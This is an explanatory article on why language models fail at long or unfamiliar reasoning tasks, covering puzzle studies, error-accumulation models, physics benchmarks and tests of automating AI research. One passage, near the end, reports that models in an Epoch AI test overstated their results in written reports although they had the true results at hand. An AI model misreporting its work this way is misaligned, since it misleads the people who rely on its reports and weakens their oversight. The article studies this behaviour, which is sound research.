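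The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more mistakes. This resembles snowballing, and larger models were no less prone to it. Reasoning models were not affected. They could also do far more steps in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

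### Irrelevant details in word problems

A model can also fail on a short problem if it follows the familiar form of the question instead of its content. To test this, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Some models scored almost as well on these as on the originals. A variant called GSM-NoOp added a clause that sounds relevant but does not change the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the added clause says that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy on GSM-NoOp fell by up to 65%.

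In another condition, the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause, which should have shown that the clause was irrelevant. These examples helped some weaker models much more than some stronger ones.

These errors fit the view that models follow common associations. In school problems nearly every number matters, so using all of them is a good rule for predicting the solution. The clause might also be ambiguous, since a reader could suppose the boy threw the small kiwis away. Extra length is a less likely explanation. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt the test with several controls. In one of them, adding harmless filler to the problems lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and 1.6 points when they wrote out their reasoning.

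### The puzzle study

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a more controversial Apple study that shares four authors with *GSM-Symbolic*. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

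Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both fell to zero accuracy on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also produced shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing may be rarer on the web.

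*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, replied that most of these failures came from the design of the experiment. Some River Crossing puzzles were impossible to solve because they had six or more pairs and a boat that held only three people. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions could exceed the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks require some 82,000 tokens, and a model in another experiment had written that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials.

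The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The output limit explains much less, because a solution for eight disks has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. Stopping early can't be the main cause either, because with eight disks the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. The program is good evidence that the models had learned the procedure, although they could have reproduced it from one of the many published solutions.

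### Later reruns of the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of output length. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

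The River Crossing results changed completely when the test used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, while the hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so 100 pairs need 197 crossings that repeat a simple routine. With a boat for three, far fewer sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

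The remaining failures on the Tower of Hanoi may come from mistakes in carrying out a known plan. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three reasoning models an explicit rule for each move of a ten-disk puzzle and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. They attribute this to attention giving slight weight to irrelevant tokens, which causes small errors that accumulate until they push the model toward a wrong token.

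Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly occur. When q is 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this, for r = 0.0001, with independent errors that give the same accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 100% |
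| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When noise accumulates, a model's accuracy stays near perfect and then falls steeply. This looks like a sudden loss of ability even though the model is doing the same thing throughout. Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, a formula based on accumulating noise fitted the results well in almost every case, while one based on independent errors did not. A good fit does not prove the mechanism, and a version in which noise accumulates more slowly fitted about as well. But the mechanism has some further support from a test on multiplication. Labelling every digit in the prompt, which should make it easier to attend to the right one, raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

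If execution is the problem, checking each step should solve it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 moves and sent each to a model separately, with only the information that move required. They sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other. If a model gives the right move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the vote picks the right move with probability

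1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, a lead of four votes would give about a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error. Their system completed it with relatively small, non-reasoning models. The researchers divided the puzzle into steps themselves, so the result concerns execution, not planning. Voting would also fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as many did on the car-wash question.

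Two experiments with small models connect these puzzles to the training loss. The models in *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) were trained on puzzles with up to eight disks. With 12 disks, they predicted at least 99.75% of the tokens correctly, but how often they got a whole solution right depended on the random starting point of training. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), the models reached a low training loss on River Crossing but solved none of the puzzles. Both results fit the view that averaging hides errors.

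### What reasoning models now do

Most of the models in the puzzle experiments date from 2025, and newer models can handle much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

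Succeeding half the time is a low standard for many uses. If errors were independent and equally likely in every minute of work, a model that completed half of all 12-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less.

Checking can make far longer chains of reasoning reliable. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If each step carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of error, a chain of 17 million steps would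 have about 4 chances in 100 million of being right. Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so mistakes made during the work did not have to remain in the final proof.

Current models also do well without a proof checker. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The models could write and run programs, and they tried each problem once with web search and once without.

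| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

GPT-6 Astra initially scored lower because several of its answers differed from the official ones. When the physicists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right in every one of these cases. It missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Faulty answer keys seem to be a wider problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum. Some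 reported reasoning failures are therefore mistakes by the people who wrote the tests.

### Failures that remain

Some of the errors in the physics test resemble errors on much simpler questions, where models follow a familiar version of a problem and miss what has changed. One problem adapted a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini and GLM used the published formulas unchanged. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a related paper it had found, although the prompt gave different ones. It did not make that mistake without web search. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, as expected from the compounding argument.

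Larger failures appear when a task has no agreed method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique trains a model on lessons from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the technique, did better but did not fully match it.

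In their written reports, the models also overstated what they had achieved. They made these confident errors even though they had run the experiments themselves and had the results available. Someone who read only the report would have no reason to doubt it. The overstatement might come from training that rewards convincing reports or from imitating papers that present their results favorably, but the test does not distinguish between these causes.

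*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test with human judges. Models worked for up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

Models show a milder version of the same pattern in ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards the group applies to its staff. By contrast, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy game with fixed rules and a clear win condition, to winning over 90% of games at its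 basic difficulty.

Company data suggest the same. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Work inside a company differs from benchmark tasks in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure reasoning alone. The research tests are also small, with one technique and two papers in total, and a few more tests could change the conclusion.

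### Difficulty, familiarity or a way to check

How hard a task is for people does not determine whether models can do it. The same generation of models that helped to prove a famous conjecture used data from the wrong paper in a physics problem, and several strong models from early 2026 advised walking to the car wash. Difficulty still matters within one kind of task, as the weaker models' physics scores show. But if it mainly determined which tasks models failed, reasoning failures would decline steadily as models improved, and low loss would hide little except how much improvement was still needed.

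Familiarity explains more of the short errors. Models subtract irrelevant kiwis and reuse five-dimensional formulas because those steps are usually right. Familiarity can also explain some of the successes, since the physics problems had new answers but known methods. Models without web search did nearly as well on them as models with it, so they had evidently memorized much of the literature. But familiarity isn't the whole explanation. Models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, which is among the most familiar puzzles, and a model could not have copied a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its training text, since none existed. If familiarity did explain everything, the view that low loss conceals shallow reasoning would be largely correct, because the average loss mostly reflects text in which the usual answer is right.

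Whether a model's work can be checked explains the widest range of results. Checking enabled small models to complete a million moves and made a 17-million-line proof trustworthy. It also matters during training, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and a calculation is easier to score than a research plan. But a checker is not always enough, because it can reject a bad idea without supplying a better one. In Epoch AI's test, the models could measure how well their techniques worked and still did not find a good one. Chandra and colleagues likewise found that current models rarely switch to a more promising question when the original proves too hard, and tend to propose new problems that experts find uninteresting.

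None of these tests varies difficulty, familiarity and checking separately, so it remains uncertain how much each one matters. If checking matters most, low loss hides unreliable reasoning more than shallow reasoning, because a base model with good coverage can produce the right step but may need a checker to pick it out.
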